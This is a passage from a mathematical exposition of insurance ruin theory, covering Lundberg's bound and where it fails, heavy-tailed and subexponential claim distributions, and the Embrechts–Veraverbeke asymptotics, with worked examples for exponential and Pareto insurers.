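| 0.4 | 0.286 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 |

Doubling the loading from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the ruin probability about 450-fold at this level of capital. This factor grows with capital because the loading acts through the exponent. However high the premium, $R$ stays below 1 here, because claims above $u$ have probability $e^{-u}$ and the ruin probability can't fall at a faster exponential rate than that.

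When the loading is small, we can approximate $R$ without knowing the whole claim distribution. Near zero,

$$\kappa(h) \approx -\theta\lambda\mu h + \tfrac12\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]\,h^2,$$

and setting this to zero gives

$$R \approx \frac{2\theta\mu}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]} .$$

This is the same as replacing the surplus with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with normally distributed changes, that has the same average growth and variance. For the exponential insurer, the approximation gives $R$ as 0.2, while the true value is 0.167. The terms left out of $\kappa$ are all positive, so the approximation always overstates $R$ and makes the insurer look safer than it is. With exponential claims, the relative error equals the loading, so it is 20% here but would be 2% for a loading of 0.02. Even a 20% error matters because $R$ is in an exponent. At a capital of 50, $e^{-0.2u}$ is less than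 a quarter of the true ruin probability.

### Independent claims

The martingale argument needs future losses to be independent of past ones. Suppose that the exponential insurer's claims come in identical pairs, perhaps because each accident damages two insured cars equally, and that accidents occur half as often as claims did before. Expected claims are unchanged, and so is the distribution of a single claim. But the insurer now effectively faces claims of twice the size at half the rate, and the equation becomes

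$$\tfrac12\big(m(2R)-1\big) = 1.2R .$$

The adjustment coefficient halves to $R = 1/12$. With capital of 50, the ruin probability rises from 0.02% to 1.3%. It still falls exponentially as capital grows, but anyone who computed $R$ from individual claims would badly underestimate the ruin probability.

A shared uncertainty that never resolves is worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the true claim rate is 1.25 instead of 1, and that the insurer never adjusts its premium rate of 1.2. If the claim rate is 1.25, expected claims exceed premiums and ruin is certain. The overall ruin probability is therefore at least 1% however much capital the insurer holds, so no exponential bound can hold.

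### Constant rates

If the claim rate varies over time and premiums vary in proportion, the bound still holds, because busy periods only run the same process faster. The bound can fail when premiums don't keep up with the claim rate.

Suppose the exponential insurer faces claims at rate 2 for the first 10 units of time and at rate 1 after that, with premiums unchanged. If it starts with capital of 5, claims in the busy period exceed capital plus premiums about two-thirds of the time, but Lundberg's bound computed from the long-run rates would be only 43%. During the busy period $\mathbb{E}[G(t)]$ grows from 1 to $e^2$, so the same proof gives $\psi(u) \le e^{2}e^{-u/6}$. This bound decays at the same exponential rate in $u$ but is 7.4 times higher, so the insurer needs another 12 units of capital to restore the original bound.

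*Insurance Risk Models in a Heterogeneous Time-Dependent Population* (Guérin, Mandjes and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version of this problem, in which the insurer covers two groups whose shares of the portfolio change over time, such as infected and uninfected people during an epidemic. The long-run mix of the two groups determines a coefficient $R_*$ in much the same way as before. The classical inequality holds with this coefficient if the mix is constant, but it can fail if the mix changes.

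Their counterexample uses Brownian surpluses rather than separate claims. Both groups earn an average profit of 0.1 per unit of time, but the standard deviation is 1 for the infected group and 2 for the other. The infected share rises from 20% towards 50%, and $R_* = 0.16$. Early on, the more volatile group makes up most of the portfolio, so the risk is always above its long-run level, and the ruin probability exceeds $e^{-0.16u}$ for every positive $u$. If the infected share starts at 70% instead, the inequality holds.

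Guérin and colleagues describe the failure as a limitation of the classical bound, given how widely it usually applies. In this example, though, the violation is tiny because the epidemic settles down quickly. Their formulas imply that the ruin probability is never more than about 2.3% above $e^{-0.16u}$. They also prove that, for Brownian surpluses with a mix that changes predictably, the ruin probability still falls at the exponential rate $R_*$. However, the bound is no longer guaranteed at a given level of capital, and a longer or more severe early period would cause a larger violation, as the busy period above did.

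The bound they offer instead is

$$\psi(u) \le e^{-R_0u},$$

where $R_0$ comes from the worst mix that can occur. It requires exponential moments for both groups' losses, and an expected profit at both the lowest and the highest share of the infected group. The proof uses the same martingale, corrected for the changing mix, and chooses $R_0$ small enough that the average of $e^{R_0D(t)}$ never grows. Only the two extreme shares need checking, because the growth rate is a convex function of the mix and so takes its largest value at one end. In the example $R_0$ is 0.077, less than half of $R_*$. At a capital of 20 the guaranteed bound is 21%, while $e^{-R_*u}$ is 4%, so the price of the guarantee is high when the worst mix lasts only a short time.

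### A finite exponential moment

The proof doesn't apply to the Pareto insurer, which has no adjustment coefficient, and no other proof could give that insurer an exponential bound. Its ruin probability is at least the chance that some record exceeds $u$, which falls like a power of $u$ and so more slowly than any exponential.

The small-loading approximation does not reveal this, because it uses only the mean and the mean square of the claims. For the Pareto insurer it gives an ordinary value of 0.067. With starting capital of 200, an insurer using this value would estimate its ruin probability at about 1.6 in a million. The chance that a single record exceeds 200 is enough to make the true probability at least 0.32%, about 2,000 times higher.

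## Light-tailed, heavy-tailed and subexponential losses

The Pareto insurer has no adjustment coefficient, so its ruin probability has no exponential bound. To find how large that probability is, we need to know how several claims add up to a very large total, and this can differ between distributions without exponential moments. Probabilists therefore sort these distributions into progressively narrower classes. Membership depends only on the far end of the tail, so two distributions that agree for all claims above a billion belong to the same classes even if they differ greatly below that.

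### Light, heavy and long tails

A distribution is light-tailed if its moment generating function $m(h)$ is finite for some positive $h$, and heavy-tailed otherwise. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, prove that a distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when its tail has no exponentially decreasing upper bound. They note that usage varies between fields. Some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with power-law tails or infinite variance, but the definition here also includes some distributions whose moments are all finite.

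When claims have a density $f$, the hazard rate $q(x) = f(x)/\bar F(x)$ often determines whether their distribution is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. It is the rate at which claims that reach size $x$ stop there. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the hazard rate tends to zero, and light-tailed if it eventually stays above some positive number. For the exponential insurer, the hazard rate is always 1. For the Pareto insurer, it is $2.5/(1.5+x)$, which is 0.22 at size 10 and 0.025 at size 100.

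A distribution is long-tailed if, for every fixed $y > 0$,

$$\frac{\bar F(x+y)}{\bar F(x)} \to 1 \quad\text{as } x \to \infty .$$

In other words, a claim that exceeds a very high level almost certainly exceeds it by at least any fixed amount. If one of the Pareto insurer's claims exceeds 10, it has an 81% chance of also exceeding 11. If it exceeds 100, it has a 98% chance of also exceeding 101. For the exponential insurer, both chances are 37%.

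Every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but some heavy-tailed distributions are not long-tailed. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2015) gives the example of the "Peter-and-Paul" distribution, in which a claim equals $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Its tail lies between $1/x$ and $2/x$, so it is very heavy, but it halves at every power of two, so it is not long. For example, a claim that exceeds 1,023 has only a 50% chance of exceeding 1,024.

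### Large sums and large maxima

The rough idea of a subexponential distribution, that a sum is large only when one of the claims is, has two equivalent precise versions. Goldie and Klüppelberg trace the first to Chistyakov (1964), who was studying branching processes, which are models of reproducing populations. It requires that for independent claims and every $n \ge 2$,

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x) \sim n\,\bar F(x) .$$

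The other definition compares the sum with the largest claim:

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x) \sim P(\max(X_1,\dots,X_n) > x) .$$

To see why they agree, note that the largest claim is at most $x$ only if all $n$ claims are, which has probability $F(x)^n$. Therefore

$$P(\max(X_1,\dots,X_n) > x) = 1 - F(x)^n = \bar F(x)\left(1 + F(x) + \dots + F(x)^{n-1}\right).$$

As $x$ grows, each of the $n$ terms in the bracket tends to 1, so the right side behaves like $n\bar F(x)$. This holds for any claims without an upper limit, light-tailed or heavy-tailed. We can therefore replace $n\bar F(x)$ in Chistyakov's definition with the probability that the maximum exceeds $x$. Chistyakov also proved that checking the definition for $n = 2$ is enough.

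Since claims are positive, a maximum above $x$ forces the sum above $x$ too. Two claims together must therefore exceed a high level at least about twice as often as one claim does. For subexponential claims this minimum is also the limit:

| Level $x$ | $P(X_1+X_2>x)/\bar F(x)$, exponential insurer | $P(X_1+X_2>x)/\bar F(x)$, Pareto insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2.53 |
| 50 | 51 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 101 | 2.05 |

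Foss and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed claims this ratio keeps returning arbitrarily close to 2. A heavy-tailed distribution can therefore fail to be subexponential only if the ratio doesn't converge. Peter-and-Paul claims are an example. Just below a large power of two the ratio is about 2, but at the power itself it is about 4, because a single claim of exactly $2^k$ doesn't exceed $2^k$, but its sum with any other claim does. The large total still comes from one large claim, so the failure is somewhat technical.

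### Conspiracies and catastrophes

Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference with a poll of 50 students whose heights total about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers total 1,025,000. Both totals are surprisingly large. The height total is probably large because many of the students are a little over six feet tall, as they might be if the basketball teams are in the class. One very tall student couldn't explain it, since even someone 8 feet 3 inches tall would raise the total by less than three feet. The follower total is probably large because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers.

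Wierman calls the pattern in the heights the "conspiracy principle" and the pattern in the followers the "catastrophe principle". *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) presents the catastrophe principle as a property of subexponential distributions. Foss and colleagues call this principle the "principle of a single big jump".

Weibull claims, with tail $e^{-x^\beta}$, show the change from one pattern to the other. Suppose that two such claims add up to a known large total, and consider the first claim's share of it. Foss and colleagues find that as the total grows:

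- if $\beta < 1$, the share is close to 0 or close to 1, with equal probability;
- if $\beta > 1$, the share is close to one half.

At $\beta = 1$ the claims are exponential. With two claims, each claim's share of the total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, however large the total, so neither pattern is clear. With more claims, exponential claims follow the conspiracy pattern. If 20 exponential claims with mean 1 add up to 200 instead of the expected 20, the average claim is 10 and the largest is about 36 on average, so most of the excess comes from the other 19.

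When subexponential claims have a large total, all but the largest claim look ordinary. Beck and colleagues show that, given a total above $x$, the second-largest claim has probability close to 1 of staying below a level that doesn't depend on $x$.

Both definitions keep the number of claims fixed while $x$ grows, so they are of little use for totals near the average. Fifty of the Pareto insurer's claims add up to 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A total above 60 is therefore not unusual and can happen without a catastrophe, but $n\bar F(x)$ gives it a probability of only 0.5%.

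### Pareto-type tails

A distribution is regularly varying with tail index $\alpha$ if, for every $c > 0$,

$$\frac{\bar F(cx)}{\bar F(x)} \to c^{-\alpha} \quad\text{as } x \to \infty .$$

Equivalently, $\bar F(x) = x^{-\alpha}\ell(x)$, where $\ell$ is slowly varying, meaning that $\ell(cx)/\ell(x)$ tends to 1 as $x \to \infty$ for every $c > 0$, as it does for a logarithm. Moments of order below $\alpha$ are finite and those of order above $\alpha$ are infinite. The Pareto insurer has $\alpha = 2.5$, so its claims have a finite variance but an infinite third moment. Doubling a large threshold divides the probability that a claim exceeds it by about $2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$, whatever the threshold. Wierman calls this property asymptotic scale invariance.

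To prove that such claims are subexponential, Goldie and Klüppelberg split the sum of two claims at $x/2$. If the total exceeds $x$, the claims can't both be $x/2$ or less. Either exactly one of them is, or both exceed $x/2$:

$$P(X_1+X_2>x) = 2\int_0^{x/2}\bar F(x-y)\,dF(y) + \bar F(x/2)^2 .$$

Now divide by $\bar F(x)$. The last term becomes

$$\bar F(x/2)\cdot\frac{\bar F(x/2)}{\bar F(x)} .$$

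The fraction tends to $2^\alpha$ and the factor in front tends to zero, so their product tends to zero. A large total is therefore very unlikely to have come from two medium-sized claims.

The ratio $\bar F(x-y)/\bar F(x)$ in the integral tends to 1 for each fixed $y$, because regularly varying tails are long. It also never exceeds $\bar F(x/2)/\bar F(x)$, which stays bounded. The integral therefore tends to 1 by the dominated convergence theorem, and the whole expression tends to 2.

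For the Pareto insurer at $x = 50$, the integral accounts for almost all of the ratio of 2.11, and the last term contributes only 0.004. For the exponential insurer, the last term is 1 at every $x$, and twice the integral is $x$. As $y$ increases, the ratio $\bar F(x-y)/\bar F(x) = e^y$ grows as fast as the density $e^{-y}$ falls, so every way of dividing the total contributes equally.

### Lognormal and Weibull claims

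Subexponential tails don't have to be power laws. For example, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the claim is normally distributed, is subexponential and therefore heavy-tailed, even though all its moments are finite.

Suppose that lognormal claims have the same mean and variance as the Pareto insurer's. About 1 in 550 lognormal claims then exceeds 20, compared with 1 in 780 Pareto claims. Pareto claims are more likely to exceed 100, but the probabilities are still similar, at 1 in 38,000 for the Pareto and 1 in 50,000 for the lognormal. The difference becomes large only at much higher thresholds, such as 1,000, where a Pareto claim is about 31 times as likely as a lognormal claim to exceed the threshold.

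The proof for Pareto-type tails doesn't cover lognormal claims, or Weibull claims with $\beta < 1$, which are also known as stretched exponentials. It needs $\bar F(x/2)/\bar F(x)$ to stay bounded, and for these claims that ratio grows without limit. But we can still use the same split if we find another bound, and Foss and colleagues provide one. Write the tail as $e^{-Q(x)}$, so that for Weibull claims $Q(x) = x^\beta$. Since $\beta < 1$, the slope of $Q$ keeps falling. Therefore, for $y \le x/2$,

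$$Q(x) - Q(x-y) \le y\,Q'(y) = \beta\,Q(y),$$

which means that

$$\frac{\bar F(x-y)}{\bar F(x)} \le \bar F(y)^{-\beta} .$$

The right side doesn't depend on $x$, and its average over the claim distribution is $1/(1-\beta)$, which is finite, so the integral tends to 1, again by dominated convergence. Setting $y = x/2$ in the bound shows that the last term in the split is at most $\bar F(x/2)^{1-\beta}$, which tends to zero. The proof fails at $\beta = 1$, where claims are exponential and therefore not subexponential.

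With $\beta = 1/2$, a single claim exceeds 100 with probability $e^{-10}$, while two claims both exceed 50 with probability $e^{-14.1}$, which is 63 times smaller. With $\beta = 1$, the two probabilities are equal. Foss and colleagues show that even the tail $e^{-x/\ln x}$, which is nearly exponential, is subexponential.

### How the classes fit together

Each class in this table contains all the classes below it:

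| Class | Behavior of the tail for large $x$ | In this class but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | It has no exponentially decreasing upper bound | Peter-and-Paul claims |
| Long-tailed | $\bar F(x+y)/\bar F(x) \to 1$ | Tails with very long exponential stretches |
| Subexponential | Two claims together exceed $x$ about twice as often as one | Lognormal claims, and Weibull claims with $\beta<1$ |
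| Regularly varying | $\bar F(cx)/\bar F(x) \to c^{-\alpha}$ | |

Wierman defines heavy tails slightly more narrowly, requiring $e^{sx}\bar F(x)$ to tend to infinity for every $s > 0$. Beck and colleagues call such distributions "strongly heavy-tailed". This class lies between the first two rows and includes the Peter-and-Paul distribution. It excludes only heavy tails that repeatedly drop to an exponentially low level and then stay nearly flat for a long time.

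Distributions that are long-tailed but not subexponential are the hardest examples to find. Foss and colleagues build one whose tail consists of exponential pieces, each decaying more slowly than the last. The decay rates tend to zero, which makes the distribution long-tailed. But each piece lasts so long that claims within it add up much as exponential claims do, and when $x$ is the end of a piece, the sum of two claims is at least three times as likely to exceed $x$ as a single claim is. The pieces have to become enormous. The tail falls to $e^{-2}$ at the end of the first piece, about $e^{-17}$ at the end of the second, and about $e^{-39{,}000{,}000}$ at the end of the third. No insurer's data would look like this, and Foss and colleagues consider practically all heavy-tailed distributions used in applications to be subexponential.

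An insurer may also combine different kinds of claims. According to Goldie and Klüppelberg, adding an independent claim with a much lighter tail to a subexponential claim leaves its tail asymptotically unchanged. Adding light-tailed business to heavy-tailed business therefore doesn't make the total light-tailed. If both claims are subexponential, their sum usually is too, but Leslie constructed an exception in 1989.

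### Capped claims

Claims with an upper limit are always light-tailed, so if the Pareto insurer pays at most 100 per claim, its claims are technically light-tailed, like the exponential insurer's. But the cap does not change the probability that two claims add up to more than 50, or to more than any other level below 100. Up to that point, large totals still come from single large claims. A total above 200 now needs at least three claims, whereas one would have been enough without the cap.

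The formal classes describe only the limit as $x$ tends to infinity, so they don't determine whether the catastrophe or the conspiracy principle applies at the levels an insurer cares about. When claims are capped, the catastrophe principle describes large totals below the cap, and the conspiracy principle describes totals far above it.

One claim can also dominate a large total when the tail is light. Beck and colleagues study a class wider than the subexponential one, in which the largest claim only has to come within a fixed distance of $x$ when the total exceeds $x$. This class includes the Peter-and-Paul distribution and some light-tailed distributions, such as the one with density proportional to $e^{-x}/(1+x^2)$. Claims with this density aren't subexponential, because two together exceed a high level about five times as often as one does. But a large total of two such claims still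 consists of one large claim and one of moderate size.

### The other meaning of "sub-exponential"

In statistics and machine-learning theory, "sub-exponential" usually means almost the opposite. There, a random variable $X$ is sub-exponential if, for some constant $K$,

$$P(|X| > t) \le 2e^{-t/K} \quad\text{for all } t \ge 0 .$$

Outside ruin theory, a random variable is also called sub-exponential if its tail is at most exponential. For insurance claims, which are never negative, this is the same as being light-tailed. The exponential insurer's claims are therefore sub-exponential in this sense but not in the ruin-theory sense, while the Pareto insurer's claims are subexponential only in the ruin-theory sense. No distribution of claims is subexponential in both senses.

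In statistics, a "sub-exponential" tail lies below an exponential curve, whereas in ruin theory a "subexponential" tail decays more slowly than any exponential. Foss and colleagues explain that this slow decay originally suggested the name, although the modern definition is stricter. The hyphen is common in statistics but doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended, so it is safer to check the definition.

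### From claims to record losses

The size of a record loss follows the integrated tail, so it matters for ruin whether the integrated tail is subexponential. This is not quite the same condition as the claims being subexponential.

Suppose claims take the values 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, …. Their mean is 3, but their tail drops by a factor of four at each power of two, so the claims are neither long-tailed nor subexponential. Integrating the tail smooths out these drops, and results proved by Foss and colleagues imply that the record losses are subexponential.

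The opposite can also happen. Foss and colleagues construct subexponential claims with a finite mean whose integrated tail is not subexponential, again by using exponential pieces of rapidly growing length. To exclude such cases, Klüppelberg introduced a slightly stronger condition,

$$\int_0^x \bar F(x-y)\,\bar F(y)\,dy \sim 2\mu\,\bar F(x),$$

which guarantees that both the claims and the record losses are subexponential. Lognormal claims, Weibull claims with $\beta < 1$ and Pareto claims with a finite mean all satisfy it, including those of the Pareto insurer.

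## The ruin probability when claims are subexponential

In 1982, Embrechts and Veraverbeke proved that if record losses are subexponential, then

$$\psi(u) \sim \frac{1}{\theta}\,\bar F_I(u) .$$

For large starting capital $u$, the ruin probability is therefore roughly the chance that a single record exceeds $u$, multiplied by the average number of records, $1/\theta$, which is 5 for the Pareto insurer. Conversely, if the ruin probability behaves like this, the record losses must be subexponential.

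### Deriving the theorem from the exact formula

Goldie and Klüppelberg start by dividing the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula by the integrated tail:

$$\frac{\psi(u)}{\bar F_I(u)} = (1-\rho)\sum_{n=1}^\infty \rho^n\,\frac{\overline{F_I^{*n}}(u)}{\bar F_I(u)} .$$

By the definition of subexponentiality, the ratio on the right tends to $n$ as $u$ grows. If we can take the limit inside the sum, the right side tends to $(1-\rho)\sum n\rho^n = \rho/(1-\rho) = 1/\theta$, which is the average number of records.

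Taking the limit inside the sum needs some justification, because at any fixed $u$ the ratio is far from $n$ when $n$ is large. For the Pareto insurer, 100 records almost certainly add up to more than 50, so at $u=50$ the hundredth ratio is about $1/\bar F_I(50) = 201$ instead of 100. A bound due to Kesten controls such terms. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\frac{\overline{F_I^{*n}}(u)}{\bar F_I(u)} \le K(1+\varepsilon)^n \quad\text{for all } n \text{ and } u .$$

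If we choose $\varepsilon < \theta$, then $\rho(1+\varepsilon) < 1$, so the terms of a convergent geometric series that doesn't depend on $u$ bound the terms of the sum. By the dominated convergence theorem, we can then exchange the limit and the sum.

To prove Kesten's bound, let $a_n$ be the largest value that the ratio for $n$ records takes at any $u$. Splitting according to the size of the first record gives

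$$\frac{\overline{F_I^{*(n+1)}}(u)}{\bar F_I(u)} \le 1 + a_n\int_0^u \frac{\bar F_I(u-y)}{\bar F_I(u)}\,dF_I(y) .$$

The integral is the ratio for two records minus 1. It tends to 1, so it is below $1+\varepsilon$ once $u$ exceeds some level $T$. For $u$ up to $T$, the left side is at most $1/\bar F_I(T)$, since no probability exceeds 1. Together these give

$$a_{n+1} \le 1 + \frac{1}{\bar F_I(T)} + (1+\varepsilon)\,a_n ,$$

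and so $a_n$ grows no faster than a constant times $(1+\varepsilon)^n$.

The converse follows from the same sum. As we saw for sums of claims, if claims have no upper limit, the $n$-th ratio is eventually at least close to $n$, so $\psi(u)/\bar F_I(u)$ cannot have a limit below $1/\theta$. The limit equals $1/\theta$ only if the $n$-th ratio tends to $n$ for every $n$. In particular, the ratio for two records must tend to 2, which makes the records subexponential. For the exponential insurer, $\psi(u)/\bar F_I(u) = \tfrac56 e^{5u/6}$, which grows without bound.

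### Why the integrated tail appears

The theorem's condition applies to the integrated tail, which determines record sizes, rather than to the claim distribution, so the theorem also covers some claims that aren't subexponential, such as the claims of 2, 4, 8, … in the last section.

Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, gives a proof that doesn't use records at all, and it shows more directly where the integral comes from. If nothing unusual has happened during the first $n$ claims, the surplus is about $u + n\theta\mu$. The next claim then causes ruin by itself only if it exceeds this amount. Adding up the chances for all $n$ gives

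$$\sum_{n\ge0}\bar F(u+n\theta\mu) \approx \frac{1}{\theta\mu}\int_u^\infty \bar F(y)\,dy = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\bar F_I(u) .$$

The claim tail $\bar F(u)$ is the chance that a given claim exceeds the starting capital. The integral also includes later claims, which have to be larger to cause ruin because the surplus has grown. A higher loading makes the surplus grow faster, which is why the factor $1/\theta$ appears.

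Zachary uses this sum to derive a lower bound on the ruin probability, assuming only that the integrated tail distribution is long-tailed. The matching upper bound requires subexponentiality and shows that all other ways ruin can occur are negligible in the limit. His argument doesn't require Poisson arrivals, and Goldie and Klüppelberg state the same limit for the Sparre Andersen model.

### How accurate the estimate is

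For the Pareto insurer, the theorem gives

$$\psi(u) \approx 5\left(\frac{1.5}{1.5+u}\right)^{1.5} .$$

At $u=0$ this is 5, which can't be a probability, and the true value is 0.83. With more capital the estimate is too low. Albrecher and Kortschak, in *On Ruin Probability and Aggregate Claim Representations for Pareto Claim Size Distributions*, describe an integral formula, originally due to Ramsay, that gives exact ruin probabilities for claims of this form. The last column of the table comes from evaluating it numerically:

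| Starting capital | Theorem's estimate | With a second term | Exact ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 1.30% | 1.53% |
| 500 | 0.082% | 0.089% | 0.090% |
| 1,000 | 0.0290% | 0.0303% | 0.0304% |

At a capital of 50, the estimate is less than half the true ruin probability. It leaves out the other records, which also use up capital. Given that one record is huge, there are about ten others on average. This is more than the overall average of five because a longer series of records has more chances to include a huge one. The others average 3 each, so together they reduce the amount that the huge record has to reach by about 30. In general, the reduction is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/(\theta\mu)$, and allowing for it adds a second term:

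$$\psi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\theta}\,\bar F_I(u) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\theta^2\mu^2}\,\bar F(u) .$$

Albrecher and Kortschak derive the same term for Pareto claims from their integral. For the Pareto insurer, this term is about $45/u$ times the first term when $u$ is large, so the simple estimate is within 10% of the true ruin probability only when capital exceeds about 450 times the mean claim.

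Glynn (2010), in *Recent Results in Heavy-tailed and Dependent Risk Theory*, states that the approximation's relative error is generally of order $1/u$ for claims with power-law tails, and calls the approximation "not very accurate". He contrasts it with Cramér's estimate for light-tailed claims, whose relative error vanishes exponentially fast.

Published calculations show similar errors. *Approximation of Ruin Probabilities via Erlangized Scale Mixtures* lists Ramsay's exact values for claims with tail $(1+x)^{-2}$ and a loading of only 1/19, or about 5%. The theorem's estimate is then $19/(1+u)$:

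| Starting capital | Theorem's estimate | Ramsay's exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.771 |
| 30 | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| 50 | 0.373 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 0.188 | 0.325 |
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The estimate is close at 30 only because it changes from too high to too low near there. At 1,000 it is still 23% too low. These claims have infinite variance, so the average record is infinite and the relative error shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/u$.

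With lognormal claims, the estimate can require even more capital to become reliable. Asmussen and Binswanger (1997), in *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*, consider a loading of 0.1 and lognormal claims with a mean of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1.8. Their benchmark ruin probabilities are 34% at a capital of 100 and 1.1% at 1,000, while the theorem gives 21% and 0.57%. The second term explains the large error, since $\mathbb{E}[X^2]/(\theta\mu)$ is about 255 for these claims, a quarter of the larger capital.

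In these examples, the estimate understates the ruin probability at the levels of capital a cautious insurer would hold. The theorem is most useful for showing how the ruin probability depends on capital and loading, and other methods are better for calculating its value. Burnecki, Miśta and Weron (2005), in *What is the best approximation of ruin probability in infinite time?*, compared 12 approximations for light-tailed and heavy-tailed claims and found that one based on the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula was the most accurate.

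We can also simulate the formula by drawing a random number of records and checking whether their sum exceeds $u$, but most runs don't end in ruin and so provide little information. Asmussen and Binswanger improve on this by discarding the largest record in each run and calculating the probability, given the others, that it would have been large enough to cause ruin. In one of their examples with Pareto claims, the benchmark ruin probability at a capital of 1,000 is 0.54%. With 1,000 runs, simple simulation gives 0.60% with a margin of error of 0.48 percentage points, while their method gives 0.53% with a margin of 0.06 percentage points.

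### Capital and loading for the two insurers

With starting capital of 50, the Pareto insurer is about 280 times as likely to be ruined as the exponential insurer. Doubling the capital to 100 divides the exponential insurer's ruin probability by about 4,200, but the Pareto insurer's by only 3.7. As starting capital increases, the effect of doubling it falls toward a factor of $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ for the Pareto insurer.

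For a ruin probability of 0.5%, the exponential insurer needs capital of 31 and the Pareto insurer needs about 180. With capital of 50, the exponential insurer has a ruin probability of 0.02%, and the Pareto insurer needs about 1,310 to match it. (The theorem's estimate is accurate at this level, giving 1,280.) Each further tenfold reduction in the ruin probability requires another 14 units of capital for the exponential insurer, while the Pareto insurer has to multiply its capital by about 4.6.

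Raising premiums doesn't help the Pareto insurer much either. The loading appears only in the factor $1/\theta$, so with large capital, doubling the loading only halves the ruin probability. The effect is somewhat larger at moderate capital, where the other records still matter. With capital of 100, raising the loading from 0.2 to 0.4 divides the ruin probability by about 2.7 for the Pareto insurer and by about 170,000 for the exponential insurer.

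### Interest, borrowing and random business time

Interest on reserves makes the ruin probability fall faster as the initial reserve $u$ grows. Goldie and Klüppelberg report that, for regularly varying claims and a constant positive interest rate, the ruin probability is asymptotically proportional to the claim tail $\bar F(u)$ instead of the integrated tail. For the Pareto insurer, it would then fall like $u^{-2.5}$ instead of $u^{-1.5}$. Reserves that earn interest grow exponentially, so late claims contribute much less to the risk.

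Aurzada and Buck (2019), in *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital*, study insurers that can continue with negative capital by borrowing at interest or using a grace period to recover. If the integrated tail is subexponential and the probability of recovery tends to zero as the deficit grows, allowing negative capital does not change the asymptotic ruin probability, because the first deficit is usually too large to recover from. For light-tailed claims, it changes the constant in front of $e^{-Ru}$ but not the exponential rate.

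Suppose that an insurer whose surplus falls below zero has a 50% chance, whatever the size of the deficit, of finding an investor who supports it until its surplus is back to zero. Aurzada and Buck's formula then implies that the ruin probability falls by one seventh for both insurers at every level of capital. The reduction is small because a rescued insurer restarts with no capital and is likely to need rescuing again.

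In *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, Klinge and Schmeck (2026) let claims arrive according to a random "business time" that runs at the same average speed as calendar time but sometimes jumps ahead, so many claims arrive at once. If these jumps have a power-law tail with index $\alpha > 1$ and the claims have lighter tails, the ruin probability falls like $u^{-(\alpha-1)}$, even for exponential claims.

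### Claims with infinite mean

If $\alpha$ is just above 1, the ruin probability falls very slowly with capital. The mean claim is infinite if the claims have a power-law tail with index below 1, or if their tail is $1/(1+x)$, which has index exactly 1. No finite premium can then satisfy the net profit condition, and the integrated tail is undefined because its definition divides by the mean.

Ruin is certain in this case, however much capital the insurer holds. To see this, imagine a second insurer that is identical except that it pays at most $M$ on each claim. Its expected payment per claim is finite but grows without limit as $M$ increases, so for large enough $M$ its expected payments exceed its premiums. The second insurer is then certain to be ruined. The first insurer pays at least as much on every claim, so it is certain to be ruined too.

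Ruin can take a long time even when it is certain. Suppose claims have tail $1/(1+x)$ and arrive at rate 1, and the insurer charges premiums at rate 10. Half of the claims are below 1, so the business looks very profitable at first. But the total of $n$ such claims grows roughly like $n\ln n$, so it typically exceeds the premiums once $\ln n$ is about 10, after some 22,000 claims. Doubling the premium rate to 20 postpones this to about 500 million claims, but ruin remains certain.

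## How ruin comes about: many bad claims or one large one

With starting capital of 50, the exponential insurer has a 0.02% chance of ruin and the Pareto insurer a 5.7% chance. The two also reach ruin in different ways. To compare them, we look only at paths that end in ruin and record how long ruin takes, what the claims are like along the way, and how far below zero the surplus falls.

Consider one cycle, a wait followed by a claim, and suppose it brings a net loss of $z$. The surplus is then $u-z$, and the chance of ruin has changed from $\psi(u)$ to $\psi(u-z)$, which equals 1 if the surplus is already negative. By Bayes' rule, knowing that ruin occurs multiplies the original probability of this net loss by

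$$\frac{\psi(u-z)}{\psi(u)} .$$

At a capital of 50, knowing that ruin occurs multiplies the likelihood of a net loss of 1 by 1.18 for the exponential insurer and by 1.04 for the Pareto insurer. As capital grows, the factor for a net loss of $z$ tends to $e^{Rz}$ if an adjustment coefficient $R$ exists. For the Pareto insurer, it tends to 1 for every fixed $z$ because the ruin probability falls so slowly. Knowing that ruin occurs therefore changes the odds of every claim a little in the light-tailed case. In the heavy-tailed case, it hardly changes the odds of ordinary claims, but it makes a claim large enough to cause ruin at once about 18 times as likely at a capital of 50.

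### Exponential tilting

Reweighting by $e^{Rz}$ is called exponential tilting. The new weights add up to 1 because $\mathbb{E}[e^{RZ}] = 1$, which is the equation for the adjustment coefficient written for a single cycle. Since $Z = X - cW$, the factor splits into $e^{RX}$ and $e^{-cRW}$, so claims and waiting times stay independent of each other. The tilted claims have density

$$\frac{e^{Rx}f(x)}{m(R)},$$

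and the tilted waiting times are exponential with rate $\lambda + cR$, which equals $\lambda\,m(R)$.

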